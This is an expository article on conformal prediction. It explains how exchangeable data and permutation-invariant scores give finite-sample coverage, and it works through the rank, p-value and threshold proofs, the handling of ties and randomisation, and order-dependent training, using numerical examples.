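# Conformal prediction: how exchangeability gives finite-sample coverage, and the choice between sample-splitting and data-augmentation scores

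## Prediction sets, coverage and exchangeable data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the single guess of any prediction rule into a set of values. The user picks a probability in advance, say 90%, and the set contains the true value with at least that probability. This holds at any sample size and for any form of data distribution, provided the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

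Conformal prediction addresses a common problem with models that return only a single answer, such as a price for a house or the label "2" for a handwritten digit. *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999) called such outputs "bare predictions" and gave the example of a recogniser trained only on clear 2s and 7s. Such a recogniser will still assign one of those labels to a scrawl halfway between them, with no sign that this label is less trustworthy than the others. A more useful answer would be the set {2, 7} for the scrawl and a range of prices for the house.

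### Coverage

Suppose there are $n$ data points $(X_1, Y_1), \ldots, (X_n, Y_n)$. Each $X_i$ holds the features of a case (floor area, district and age for a house, the pixels for a digit) and $Y_i$ is the response, the thing to predict. A new case arrives with known features $X_{n+1}$ and an unknown response $Y_{n+1}$. From all of this the method computes a prediction set $C(X_{n+1})$, a set of possible responses meant to contain the true one. The user fixes an error level $\alpha$ and requires

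$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The probability on the left is the coverage, and $\alpha = 0.1$ puts the target at 90%.

That probability averages over the randomness in all $n + 1$ points, the available data as well as the new case, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. This is why it is called marginal coverage. Suppose a thousand analysts each collect a fresh data set of $n$ points, build a prediction set for one new case, and then look up the answer. On average, at least 900 of them find the answer inside their set. An analyst who uses a single data set to predict a thousand new cases is instead measuring the coverage for that data set, which might be 87% or 93% depending on which data they happened to collect. Among houses of one unusual kind, the share could be lower still.

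Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, make the same point with bets. With 95% coverage, it is safe to offer 19 to 1 on the set containing the truth, provided the offer comes before anyone has seen the data. Afterwards, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it. With only two possible labels, for example, the set sometimes contains both, so it must be right, and is sometimes empty, so it must be wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with 95% coverage, which describes the procedure and not any particular set it produces.

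Coverage alone is also easy to achieve. A procedure that ignores the data and returns the whole real line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage, but it is useless. A good method should therefore reach the target coverage with small sets. Conformal prediction reaches the target whatever the underlying prediction rule, but a poor rule leads to large sets.

### What the textbook interval assumes

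Statistics had prediction intervals with exact coverage long before this. In 1935 R. A. Fisher gave one for the simplest case, where there are no features and the observations are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. After $m$ observations with average $\bar z$ and sample standard deviation $s$, the interval for the next one is

$$\bar z \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + 1/m},$$

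where $t$ comes from a table of the t-distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom. Shafer and Vovk work it through on 19 counts that the students of Emanuel Czuber produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. The counts average 16.53, and the 95% interval for the twentieth runs from about 9.4 to 23.7. (The tutorial prints 9.55 to 23.51, which leaves out the square-root factor. The whole numbers inside, 10 to 23, are the same either way.) The twentieth count was 16.

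The regression version, which most statistics packages report, centres the interval on the least-squares prediction and widens it for features far from the bulk of the data. It assumes that the average response is a linear function of the features and that the errors are normal with constant variance. Under these assumptions, as Tibshirani and colleagues note, the interval has exactly $1 - \alpha$ coverage at every feature value, which is stronger than marginal coverage.

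When the normality assumption is false, the coverage can be too high or too low. For example, if responses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model for waiting times, the nominal 99% interval from Fisher's formula with unlimited data runs from −1.58 to 3.58. It misses 2.8% of new draws, almost three times the intended 1%. The nominal 90% interval covers about 93%. More data would not help, because the mean and variance are already exact and the error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

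### Exchangeable data

Conformal prediction assumes that the data points are exchangeable, instead of assuming a particular shape for their distribution. Let $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ denote a data point. The points $Z_1, \ldots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$, the reordered list $Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}$ has the same joint distribution as the original. Because the new point $Z_{n+1}$ is included, this condition relates it to the $n$ points already observed.

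Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed, data) are exchangeable. Their joint probability is a product with one factor per point, and reordering the factors does not change the product. Many results about conformal prediction assume i.i.d. data for convenience.

Exchangeability is weaker than the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two black ones, and we draw two without replacement. Red then black has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and black then red has probability 2/5 × 3/4, also 3/10. The order makes no difference, but the draws are dependent, because after a red ball the chance of another red falls from 3/5 to 1/2. In practice, if someone shuffles a fixed file of records at random and sets one aside as the "new" one, the shuffle makes the records exchangeable, however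 they were produced.

Exchangeable data can also be positively dependent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, one of two coins is chosen at random and tossed twice. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the other lands tails with probability 0.9. Two heads has probability 0.41, as does two tails, and each mixed result has probability 0.09. A first head raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.82, but the tosses are exchangeable because the two mixed results are equally likely. Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, describe the same structure in panel data. One person's errors over several years share a fixed personal component, so they are correlated,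 but shuffling the years does not change their joint distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent, identically distributed draws, as in the coin example. A finite exchangeable sequence need not be such a mixture, and the urn above is a counterexample.

A drifting time series is not exchangeable. If house prices rise year after year, the last price in the list tends to be the highest, so swapping the first and last entries changes the list's distribution. A series without drift can also fail to be exchangeable. Daily temperatures within one season may all have roughly the same distribution, but neighbouring days resemble each other more than distant ones, so reordering the days changes their joint distribution. Paul and Schaffer warn that the basic method cannot handle time series without modification, and how much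 coverage is lost depends on how far the data have drifted.

Exchangeability must hold for the features too. If an experimenter deliberately picks $X_{n+1}$ from a region that contains none of the earlier points, the $n + 1$ pairs are not exchangeable, even if the relation between features and response is the same everywhere. Vovk and colleagues noted in 1999 that when the features are given constants and only the responses are random, even classification is impossible without further assumptions.

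### The bag

A second definition of exchangeability makes the coverage proof easier to see. Shafer and Vovk illustrate it with a bag of tiles. Someone writes five observed values on separate tiles and shakes them in the bag. A second person opens the bag and finds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, with no record of their order. These tiles have 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 distinct orderings. The original values were exchangeable if, for every possible content of the bag, all distinct orderings are equally likely. If they were exchangeable, each ordering here has probability 1/30, and the chance that the last value observed was a 4 is 2/5, because two of the five tiles are 4s.

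"The bag" means the data without their order. In the prediction problem it holds $n + 1$ points, including the new one. If the points are all distinct, then given the bag, each has probability $1/(n+1)$ of being the new one, whatever the unknown distribution is. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the bag as a sufficient statistic for the class of exchangeable distributions, meaning that once the bag is known, the probabilities of the orderings are the same for every distribution in the class.

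*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) proved the coverage guarantee by treating the data as arriving in two stages. The first stage gives an unordered collection of points, which can be any collection. The second puts the points in random order, which determines which one is the new point. The random ordering alone is enough for the guarantee, because it makes the new point equally likely to hold any rank among the others.

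### Scores

Data points such as house records or images have no natural order from ordinary to odd, so ranking them requires a score. A score is a function $s((x, y); D)$ that measures how badly the point $(x, y)$ fits a data set $D$, and a larger score means a stranger point. Some papers use the opposite sign and measure how well a point conforms, so their formulas can look reversed.

For regression the standard choice is the absolute residual,

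$$s((x, y); D) = |y - \hat f(x; D)|,$$

where $\hat f(x; D)$ is the prediction at $x$ of a model fitted to $D$. If the model predicts 300,000 for a house, a price of 340,000 scores 40,000, and so does a price of 260,000. For classification, one choice that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe is minus the estimated probability of the label, $-\hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose a recogniser gives the scrawled digit a probability of 0.7 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 7. Then "2" scores −0.7 and "7" scores −0.3, so "7" is the stranger label of the two. The minus sign is there only to keep large scores strange.

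To build a prediction set from a score, we substitute each candidate value $y$ for the unknown response, compute the score of $(X_{n+1}, y)$, and keep $y$ if that score is not too large compared with the scores of the available points. With the absolute residual and a model fitted beforehand on other data, the values we keep form an interval centred on the model's prediction. With the probability score, they are all the labels whose estimated probability meets some threshold. The two main constructions differ in the data set $D$ used to fit the score, which is either a separate part of the data or all of the data with the candidate point added.

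The choice of score can greatly change the size and shape of the prediction sets, but it does not affect the coverage guarantee. Squaring the absolute residual leaves the sets unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores, which squaring preserves. Replacing the model used to compute the residual can change them a lot. If the model is fitted beforehand, the absolute residual gives every new case an interval of the same width. If expensive houses are harder to price than cheap ones, the intervals will be too wide for cheap houses and too narrow for expensive ones, although average coverage over all houses still meets the target.

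### Where the method comes from

The idea of distribution-free prediction goes back at least to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 asked how large a sample must be for its smallest and largest values to enclose a desired share of any continuous population with a specified probability, as *Wilks Tolerance Limit Sample Sizes* summarises it. (For a 90% share with 95% probability, the answer is 46.) Such "tolerance regions" used order alone, as conformal prediction does, but nobody had built them for the high-dimensional problems of machine learning. In 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders approached those problems through Andrei Kolmogorov's algorithmic theory of randomness. They replaced its universal measure of how unusual a data sequence is, which no computer can calculate, with a computable one. They trained a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, on the data with the new example included, and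 ranked the new example by the weight the classifier placed on it. This required a new computation for every new example, which Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided in 2002 by splitting the data, fitting the model on one part and computing scores on the other. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the theory in the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005, with a second edition in 2022). *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) dates the method's reintroduction to statisticians to a 2013 paper by Jing Lei and colleagues.

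## Why the rank of a new score is uniform, and how that gives coverage

The proof of coverage is mostly counting. Let $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ be the scores of the available points and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new point with its true response filled in. We can't compute $S_{n+1}$ in advance because the true response is unknown, but the proof only requires it to have a distribution. We assume that the $n + 1$ scores are exchangeable (the next section explains when they are) and, for now, that no two are equal.

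### The uniform rank

The rank of a score is its place when the $n + 1$ scores are sorted from smallest to largest. We claim that $S_{n+1}$ has each rank from 1 to $n + 1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$.

For any rank $j$, exactly one of the $n + 1$ scores has that rank, so the probabilities $P(S_i \text{ has rank } j)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n + 1$ add up to 1. These probabilities are equal because, by exchangeability, swapping $S_i$ with $S_{n+1}$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and the swap turns the event "$S_i$ has rank $j$" into the event "$S_{n+1}$ has rank $j$". Each probability is therefore $1/(n+1)$.

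It may help to picture the $n$ available scores as cuts on the number line. They leave $n + 1$ gaps, and the new score is equally likely to land in any of them, however wide or narrow they are. The last gap runs to infinity, but even for a distribution with very heavy tails it has the same probability as the others. (This averages over the available scores too. Once they are known, the gaps are no longer equally likely, and a later section takes up what follows from that.)

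### The conformal p-value

A uniform rank gives a test of whether a point is strange. The conformal p-value of the new point is the share of all $n + 1$ points whose score is at least as large as its own:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the new point, whose score always ties with itself. Suppose a model fitted beforehand predicts 300,000 for a house, and its errors on nine other houses, in thousands, were 3, 5, 8, 12, 14, 19, 22, 31 and 40. A candidate price of 335,000 has a score of 35. Only one of the nine errors is at least that large, so the p-value is $(1 + 1)/10 = 0.2$. A candidate of 325,000 has a score of 25, and two errors are at least that large, so its p-value is $(1 + 2)/10 = 0.3$.

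For the true response, $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$. Without ties, $(n+1)p$ is the rank of the new score counted from the top, which is uniform as well. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ when this rank is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, and $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ of the $n + 1$ possible ranks satisfy that ($\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down). Hence

$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

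If ties are possible, the equality becomes "at most". *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) has a short proof. Each score gets an independent random number, used only to order tied scores, so the new score's rank from the top is uniform as before. The p-value counts every score tied with the new one, whereas the tie-broken rank may count only some of them, so $(n+1)p$ is at least as large as that rank. Ties therefore cannot make the event $p \le \alpha$ more likely. The random numbers are used only in the proof, not to compute the p-value.

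Without the 1 in the numerator, the p-value would be 0 whenever the new score is the largest, which happens with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 10 available points, a test at level 0.001 would then reject an ordinary point about 9% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that practitioners commonly made the same mistake in permutation tests, which compare a statistic with its values on reshuffled data, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 how badly it can inflate the error rate.

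The conformal p-value $p$ is the p-value of a permutation test whose statistic is the last entry in the list of scores. Each score comes last in $n!$ of the $(n+1)!$ reorderings of the list, so the share of reorderings whose last entry is at least $S_{n+1}$ equals the share of scores that are at least $S_{n+1}$, which is $p$.

The prediction set consists of every candidate value whose p-value is above $\alpha$. If the response is a price, this means testing infinitely many candidates, but no correction for multiple testing is needed because only one candidate is the true response. The set misses the true response only if that candidate's p-value is at most $\alpha$, which has probability at most $\alpha$. The p-values of the false candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

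### The threshold rule

The same set has a description without p-values. Since $\#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\} = n - \#\{i \le n : S_i < S_{n+1}\}$, the condition $p > \alpha$ rearranges to

$$\#\{i \le n : S_i < S_{n+1}\} < (1-\alpha)(n+1).$$

The left side is a whole number, so it is below $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ exactly when it is below

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up. And fewer than $k$ of the available scores lie strictly below $S_{n+1}$ exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of them. So the rule is to keep a candidate if its score is at most the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ other scores. Every step holds with ties.

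For the nine houses and $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = \lceil 0.8 \times 10 \rceil = 8$, and the eighth smallest error is 31. The prediction set runs from 269,000 to 331,000, so it includes 325,000 and excludes 335,000, which matches the result from the p-values. The same threshold applies to every candidate because the model was fitted beforehand. If the candidate is included in the data used for fitting, the other scores depend on it, and each candidate has its own threshold.

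The threshold in this rule comes from $n$ scores, but the rank argument uses the rank of $S_{n+1}$ among all $n + 1$. The replacement lemma, as Angelopoulos and colleagues call it, connects the two. For $k \le n$, $S_{n+1}$ is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores if and only if it is at most the $k$-th smallest of all $n + 1$.

For the proof, let $a$ be the $k$-th smallest of the first $n$ scores and $b$ the $k$-th smallest of all $n + 1$. Adding a number to a list never raises its $k$-th smallest value, so $b \le a$. Therefore, if $S_{n+1} \le b$, then $S_{n+1} \le a$. If $S_{n+1} > b$, then removing $S_{n+1}$ from the $n + 1$ scores does not change the $k$-th smallest value, so $a = b$ and $S_{n+1} > a$.

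*Conformal Graph Prediction with Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) reaches the same result by replacing the unknown new score with $+\infty$ and taking the $k$-th smallest of the $n + 1$ values. This version handles $k = n + 1$ without a special case, since the threshold is then $+\infty$.

Coverage now follows in one line. The set contains the true response when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n + 1$ scores. Without ties this means a rank from 1 to $k$, and each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$:

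$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1, so $k$ is at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and less than $(1-\alpha)(n+1) + 1$. Dividing by $n + 1$ gives

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;<\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound goes back to Vovk. The upper bound is more recent, and *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2017) presented it as new. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but it does not directly limit the width of the set.

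### Why the plain quantile falls short

For 90% coverage with $n = 10$ available scores, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score with $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 11 \rceil = 10$, which is the largest of the ten. The new score is equally likely to have any of eleven ranks, so it falls at or below this threshold with probability 10/11, or 90.9%. The 90% quantile of the ten scores, meaning the smallest value with at least 90% of them at or below it, is only the ninth smallest. Using it as the threshold would give coverage of 9/11, or 81.8%.

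In slides on the subject, Ryan Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, introduces the correction as a "small tweak" to the plain quantile, which is right only in the limit of large samples. How small the tweak is depends on $n$:

| Available scores $n$ | Plain 90% quantile: rank used | Coverage | Corrected rule: rank used | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9 | 90.0% |
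| 10 | 9 | 81.8% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 18 | 85.7% | 19 | 90.5% |
| 50 | 45 | 88.2% | 46 | 90.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 89.1% | 91 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 89.9% | 901 | 90.0% |

At $n = 9$ the plain and corrected quantiles agree, because rounding up happens to add the missing rank. In general, the plain quantile's coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by at most $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$, so with a thousand scores the correction makes little difference to average coverage.

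The correction can also be expressed as a stricter limit on the error rate, the share of available points that score above the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the conformal threshold is the smallest one that keeps this share at or below $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$, rather than $\alpha$. For $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 9.1%, so at most nine points may score above the threshold, compared with ten if the limit were $\alpha$. For $n = 10$ and the same $\alpha$, the limit is 1%, so no points may score above it.

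With $n = 8$ the limit is negative. Here $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 9 \rceil = 9$, and eight scores have no ninth smallest. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible value: any price, or all ten digits. This is unhelpful, but no finite rank would do, since even the largest of eight scores covers only 8/9, or 88.9%. To avoid it we need $k \le n$, which means

$$(1-\alpha)(n+1) \le n \iff \alpha(n+1) \ge 1 \iff n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

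That is 9 scores for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The smallest value $p$ can take is $1/(n+1)$, and no candidate can be ruled out while this exceeds $\alpha$. Fisher's interval from the previous section is finite at any level after only two observations, because the assumption of a normal distribution determines how far out the unseen tail goes, which ranks cannot do.

### Ties and randomisation

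Ties can raise coverage. By exchangeability, each of the $n + 1$ scores has the same chance of lying at or below the $k$-th smallest, so this chance equals the expected fraction of scores that do. Without ties, that fraction is $k/(n+1)$. If the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th smallest scores are equal, more than $k$ scores lie at or below that value, so the fraction is larger.

Ties among scores can push coverage well above the target. Suppose a classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the target coverage is 90%, and the score is 0 if the label matches the classifier's answer and 1 otherwise. With many available points, about 30% of the scores are 1, so the threshold is almost certainly 1 and the prediction set contains every label. The set then has 100% coverage but is useless. If all the scores are equal, $p = 1$ for every candidate and nothing is ever excluded, however large the data set is.

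Two upper bounds on coverage allow for ties. Angelopoulos and colleagues add to $k/(n+1)$ the probability that the new score equals at least one of the others. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead uses the largest number $m$ of scores that can share one value. At most $k - 1 + m$ scores can lie at or below the $k$-th smallest, so coverage is at most $1 - \alpha + m/(n+1)$, and $m = 1$ gives the bound for scores without ties. Neither bound is always tighter. For example, if there are 1,000 scores, including the new one, and every value occurs exactly twice, the new score is certain to have a tie. The first bound then exceeds 1 and gives no information, while the second limits coverage to 90.2% for a 90% target.

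This argument assumes that a score equal to the threshold is accepted. In their full conformal method, Lei and colleagues instead count the scores at or below the candidate's, including its own, and keep the candidate if the count is at most $k$. The two rules agree when there are no ties, but with ties the second can have zero coverage. Suppose every response in a population is 0 and the model predicts the average. For the candidate 0, all $n + 1$ residuals are 0, so the count is $n + 1$. This is more than $k$ once there are enough data for a finite threshold, so the rule rejects the only value that ever occurs. Their theorem assumes a continuous distribution only for the upper bound, but with this way of counting the lower bound also needs an assumption about ties.

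A random tie-break, which Lei and colleagues suggest in a remark, restores coverage of $k/(n+1)$. That can still be above the target because of the rounding in $k$. A slightly different use of randomness removes both the ties and the rounding. Draw one number $\xi$ uniformly between 0 and 1, use it for all candidates, and replace the p-value by

$$p(\xi) = \frac{\#\{i \le n+1 : S_i > S_{n+1}\} + \xi \cdot \#\{i \le n+1 : S_i = S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

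Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting set has coverage of exactly $1 - \alpha$, because $p(\xi)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for the true response. Suppose we know the values of all the scores but not which one belongs to the new point. If $m$ scores share a value and $r$ are larger, the new score is one of the $m$ with probability $m/(n+1)$, in which case $p(\xi)$ is uniform between $r/(n+1)$ and $(r+m)/(n+1)$, an interval of length $m/(n+1)$. These intervals, one for each distinct score value, fill the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping, and each has a probability equal to its length.

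With $n = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no ties, this randomised rule always excludes the true response if its score is the largest of the eleven, and excludes it one time in ten if its score is the second largest. The probability of exclusion is therefore $1/11 + 0.1/11 = 0.1$. With $n = 8$, the rule uses the largest of the eight scores as the threshold nine times out of ten and returns every value the tenth time. With no data, it returns everything with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, which is the useless procedure from the previous section. Randomising removes the excess coverage, which is less than $1/(n+1)$ when there are no ties, but it means that two people with the same data and model can get different sets.

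### Slips of one rank

An off-by-one error in the rank can make a p-value too small. Lei and colleagues describe $1 - \pi$ as a valid p-value, where $\pi$ is the share of the $n + 1$ residuals at or below the new one, but $1 - \pi$ leaves out the new point itself. With $n = 19$, $1 - \pi$ is at most 0.05 whenever no more than one of the other residuals is larger than the new one. This has probability 2/20, so a test at level 0.05 rejects at twice the stated rate. Their prediction interval uses the right rank, so this error does not affect it.

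*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Robert Tibshirani, 2019), a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, sets its cutoff slightly too low, though this preserves coverage. Its scores have the opposite sign, so a larger score means a more typical point, and it ranks the new point from the strangest upwards. This rank divided by $n + 1$ is the conformal p-value. The paper's rule keeps a point if the rank is at least $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, while the sharp rule requires the rank to be strictly greater than $(n+1)\alpha$.

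At $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $(n+1)\alpha$ is 1. Every rank is at least 1, so Guan and Tibshirani's rule excludes nothing and covers 100%. The sharp rule excludes rank 1 and covers 19/20, the intended 95%. Their 2022 version in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* has the same $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, so the slip was not corrected in review.

Their claim of at least $1 - \alpha$ coverage still holds, because the rule keeps one more rank than it needs to. The extra rank adds $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage and makes the sets somewhat larger. Their experiment on handwritten digits splits 10,000 training images from six classes into two halves, which leaves roughly 830 images per class to rank against, so the extra rank adds about 0.12 percentage points. The effect is larger for a rare class, because they rank each class separately. At $\alpha = 0.05$ their rule needs 39 points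 before it can exclude anything, while the sharp rule needs 19, so a class with 30 points to rank against would appear in every prediction set.

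## Permutation-invariant scores: what the proof needs and what it does not

The rank argument needs $n + 1$ exchangeable scores, but we assumed exchangeable data. Exchangeable data give exchangeable scores if the score does not depend on the order of the data set it was fitted on.

Let $D = (z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1})$ be a data set and $D_\sigma$ the same list reordered by a permutation $\sigma$. A score is permutation-invariant if

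$$s(z; D) = s(z; D_\sigma)$$

for every point $z$, every data set $D$ and every $\sigma$. Such a score can use everything in the bag, including repeated values, but nothing about the order. The absolute residual from a least-squares fit qualifies, because the fit minimises a sum of squared errors and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A score fitted beforehand on other data also qualifies, since it does not use $D$ at all.

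### From exchangeable data to exchangeable scores

Let $D$ contain the $n$ available points and the new point with its true response, and let $S_i = s(Z_i; D)$. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, prove that these scores are exchangeable by looking at the function $f$ that turns a list of $n + 1$ points into the list of their scores:

$$f(z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1}) = \big(s(z_1; z), \ldots, s(z_{n+1}; z)\big), \qquad z = (z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1}).$$

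Take the numbers 3, 4 and 8, and let the score be the distance from the mean. The mean is 5 and the scores are 2, 1 and 3. If the numbers arrive as 8, 3, 4, the mean is still 5 and the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Reordering the data has reordered the scores in the same way and changed nothing else. This holds for every invariant score, so $f(z_\sigma) = f(z)_\sigma$. Therefore

$$(S_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, S_{\sigma(n+1)}) = f(Z)_\sigma = f(Z_\sigma) \overset{d}{=} f(Z) = (S_1, \ldots, S_{n+1}),$$

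where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The second equality uses invariance. The step marked $d$ uses exchangeability of the data: $Z_\sigma$ and $Z$ have the same distribution, so applying the same function to both gives results with the same distribution. The new point has to be in $D$ because otherwise no single function $f$ would treat all $n + 1$ positions alike.

The proof does not require the score to be independent of the points it ranks. In the example, the mean depends on all three numbers, and the deviations from it add up to zero, so any two deviations determine the third. The scores are strongly dependent but still exchangeable. Ordinary model validation needs held-out data because a model's error on the points it was fitted to can differ from its error on new points. Here the model is fitted to every point, including the new one, so overfitting may shrink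 the scores but does not favor any position in the list.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a second proof with a slightly stronger result. Once we know the bag, an invariant score is a fixed function, and the new point is equally likely to be any of the $n + 1$ points in the bag. Coverage is therefore at least $1 - \alpha$ for each possible bag, not only on average over bags.

### Leaving the new point out of the fit

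If we fit a model to only the $n$ available points, their residuals tend to be smaller than the new point's, because the model was chosen to fit them. A nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the response of the closest training point, is an extreme case. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so all $n$ residuals are zero. If the new response has a continuous distribution, its residual is almost surely positive and therefore the largest. The threshold is zero, so the prediction set is a single number with coverage 0.

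If we add the candidate to the training data, the rule reproduces the candidate as well. All $n + 1$ residuals are zero, every p-value is 1, and the set contains every possible response. The coverage guarantee holds again, but this model and score give no information about which responses are plausible.

We may leave a point out of the fit used to score it, provided that we do so for every point. If we score each $Z_i$ with a model fitted to the other $n$ points, the score depends only on $Z_i$ and the bag, so the proof applies.

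### A score that depends on order

Let the data be numbers without features, all distinct, and define

$$s(z; D) = -\,|z - \text{last element of } D|.$$

The last element of $D$ is the new point, so its score is 0. Every other point has a negative score. The new point therefore always has the strictly largest score and a p-value of $1/(n+1)$, even if it is typical of the data. If $\alpha$ is at least $1/(n+1)$, the method always rejects the true response, so its coverage is 0.

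A two-point example shows which step of the proof breaks. The list $(3, 8)$ has scores $(-5, 0)$, and so does the swapped list $(8, 3)$. An invariant score would give $(0, -5)$ for the second list. Here the last position gets the score 0 whichever number is there.

Removing the minus sign reverses the error. The new point then always has the smallest score, so its p-value is 1 and the method never rejects anything. An order-dependent score can therefore raise or lower coverage, and the output does not show which has happened.

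### Training that depends on order

Few people would choose the score above, but many training algorithms also depend on the order of the data to a lesser degree. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, updates the model on one data point or small batch at a time, so later points can have more influence on the final model than earlier ones.

A running average shows the size of the effect. The estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each number in turn, and each number's score is its distance from the final estimate. The new point comes last, so the final step pulls the estimate towards it and reduces its score by a tenth. Most of the earlier points have lost nearly all of their influence by then. For a long list of independent standard normal draws, the nominal 90% set covers about 93%. This error is in the safe direction, but more data will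 not remove it.

Shuffling all $n + 1$ points at random before the fit repairs this, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The shuffled list has the same distribution whatever order the points started in. The shuffle has to include the new point. If we shuffle only the $n$ available points and feed in the new one last, the running average still covers 93%. Sorting the points by a fixed rule before training also works and involves no randomness.

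Shuffling can make the model much less accurate if the order is informative, for example when recent data are more relevant than old data. The order of exchangeable data is uninformative, so this loss occurs only where the coverage guarantee was already in doubt. For non-exchangeable data, Barber, Candès and colleagues swap the new point with one randomly chosen earlier point before fitting, which leaves the rest of the order intact.

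### Random training

Training is often random as well, for example when a random seed sets the initial weights or the batch order. Strict invariance is then too strong a requirement, because two runs on the same list can give different models. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) instead uses a definition from Kim and Barber, which requires that for every reordering of the data, a matching change of the random seed gives the same fitted model. Stochastic gradient descent with a random visiting order meets this definition, because we can renumber the visits to match the reordered data.

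A looser condition than permutation invariance is that reordering the data leaves the distribution of the fitted model unchanged. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that this is not always enough to guarantee coverage. Its simplest counterexample has two available points and a new one, and the "training" ignores the data and returns a random number as the score. The two available points share one random number, and the new point gets an independent one. Each score on its own has the same distribution however we order the data. But the new score is the largest with probability 1/2, when this probability would be at most 1/3 if the scores were exchangeable. At $\alpha = 1/3$, coverage is therefore 1/2 instead of at least 2/3. A more elaborate version produces the same failure with a single training algorithm and one seed for all three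 fits.

Sornwanee lists four earlier papers that took the looser condition to be sufficient, including the one by Barber, Candès and colleagues. The objection is right for methods that fit a separate model for each score, such as the leave-one-out rule. The looser condition is sufficient if all $n + 1$ scores come from one fit, because the scores are then the values of one random function at the $n + 1$ points, and reordering the data does not change the distribution of that function.

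Sornwanee proves that coverage holds for separate fits if they are independent given any randomness they share, and if reordering the data does not change the distribution of any fit. A user can therefore start every fit from the same initial weights and draw a new batch order each time. Reusing one seed for all the batch orders, a common way to make results reproducible, does not meet these conditions and can break the guarantee.

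### The permutation test behind the p-value

Conformal prediction is often described as testing, for each candidate $y$, the hypothesis that the unknown response equals $y$. Tibshirani and colleagues propose a different hypothesis: that the $n + 1$ points, with $y$ filled in, come from an exchangeable distribution. The standard test of this is a permutation test. Choose any statistic $T$ of the ordered list, and compute the share of all orderings on which it is at least as large as on the observed one:

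$$p = \frac{1}{(n+1)!} \sum_{\sigma} 1\{T(Z_\sigma) \ge T(Z)\}.$$

Given the bag, all $(n+1)!$ orderings are equally likely, so $T(Z)$ is a uniform random draw from the list of values in the sum. The rank argument then gives $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for any statistic $T$.

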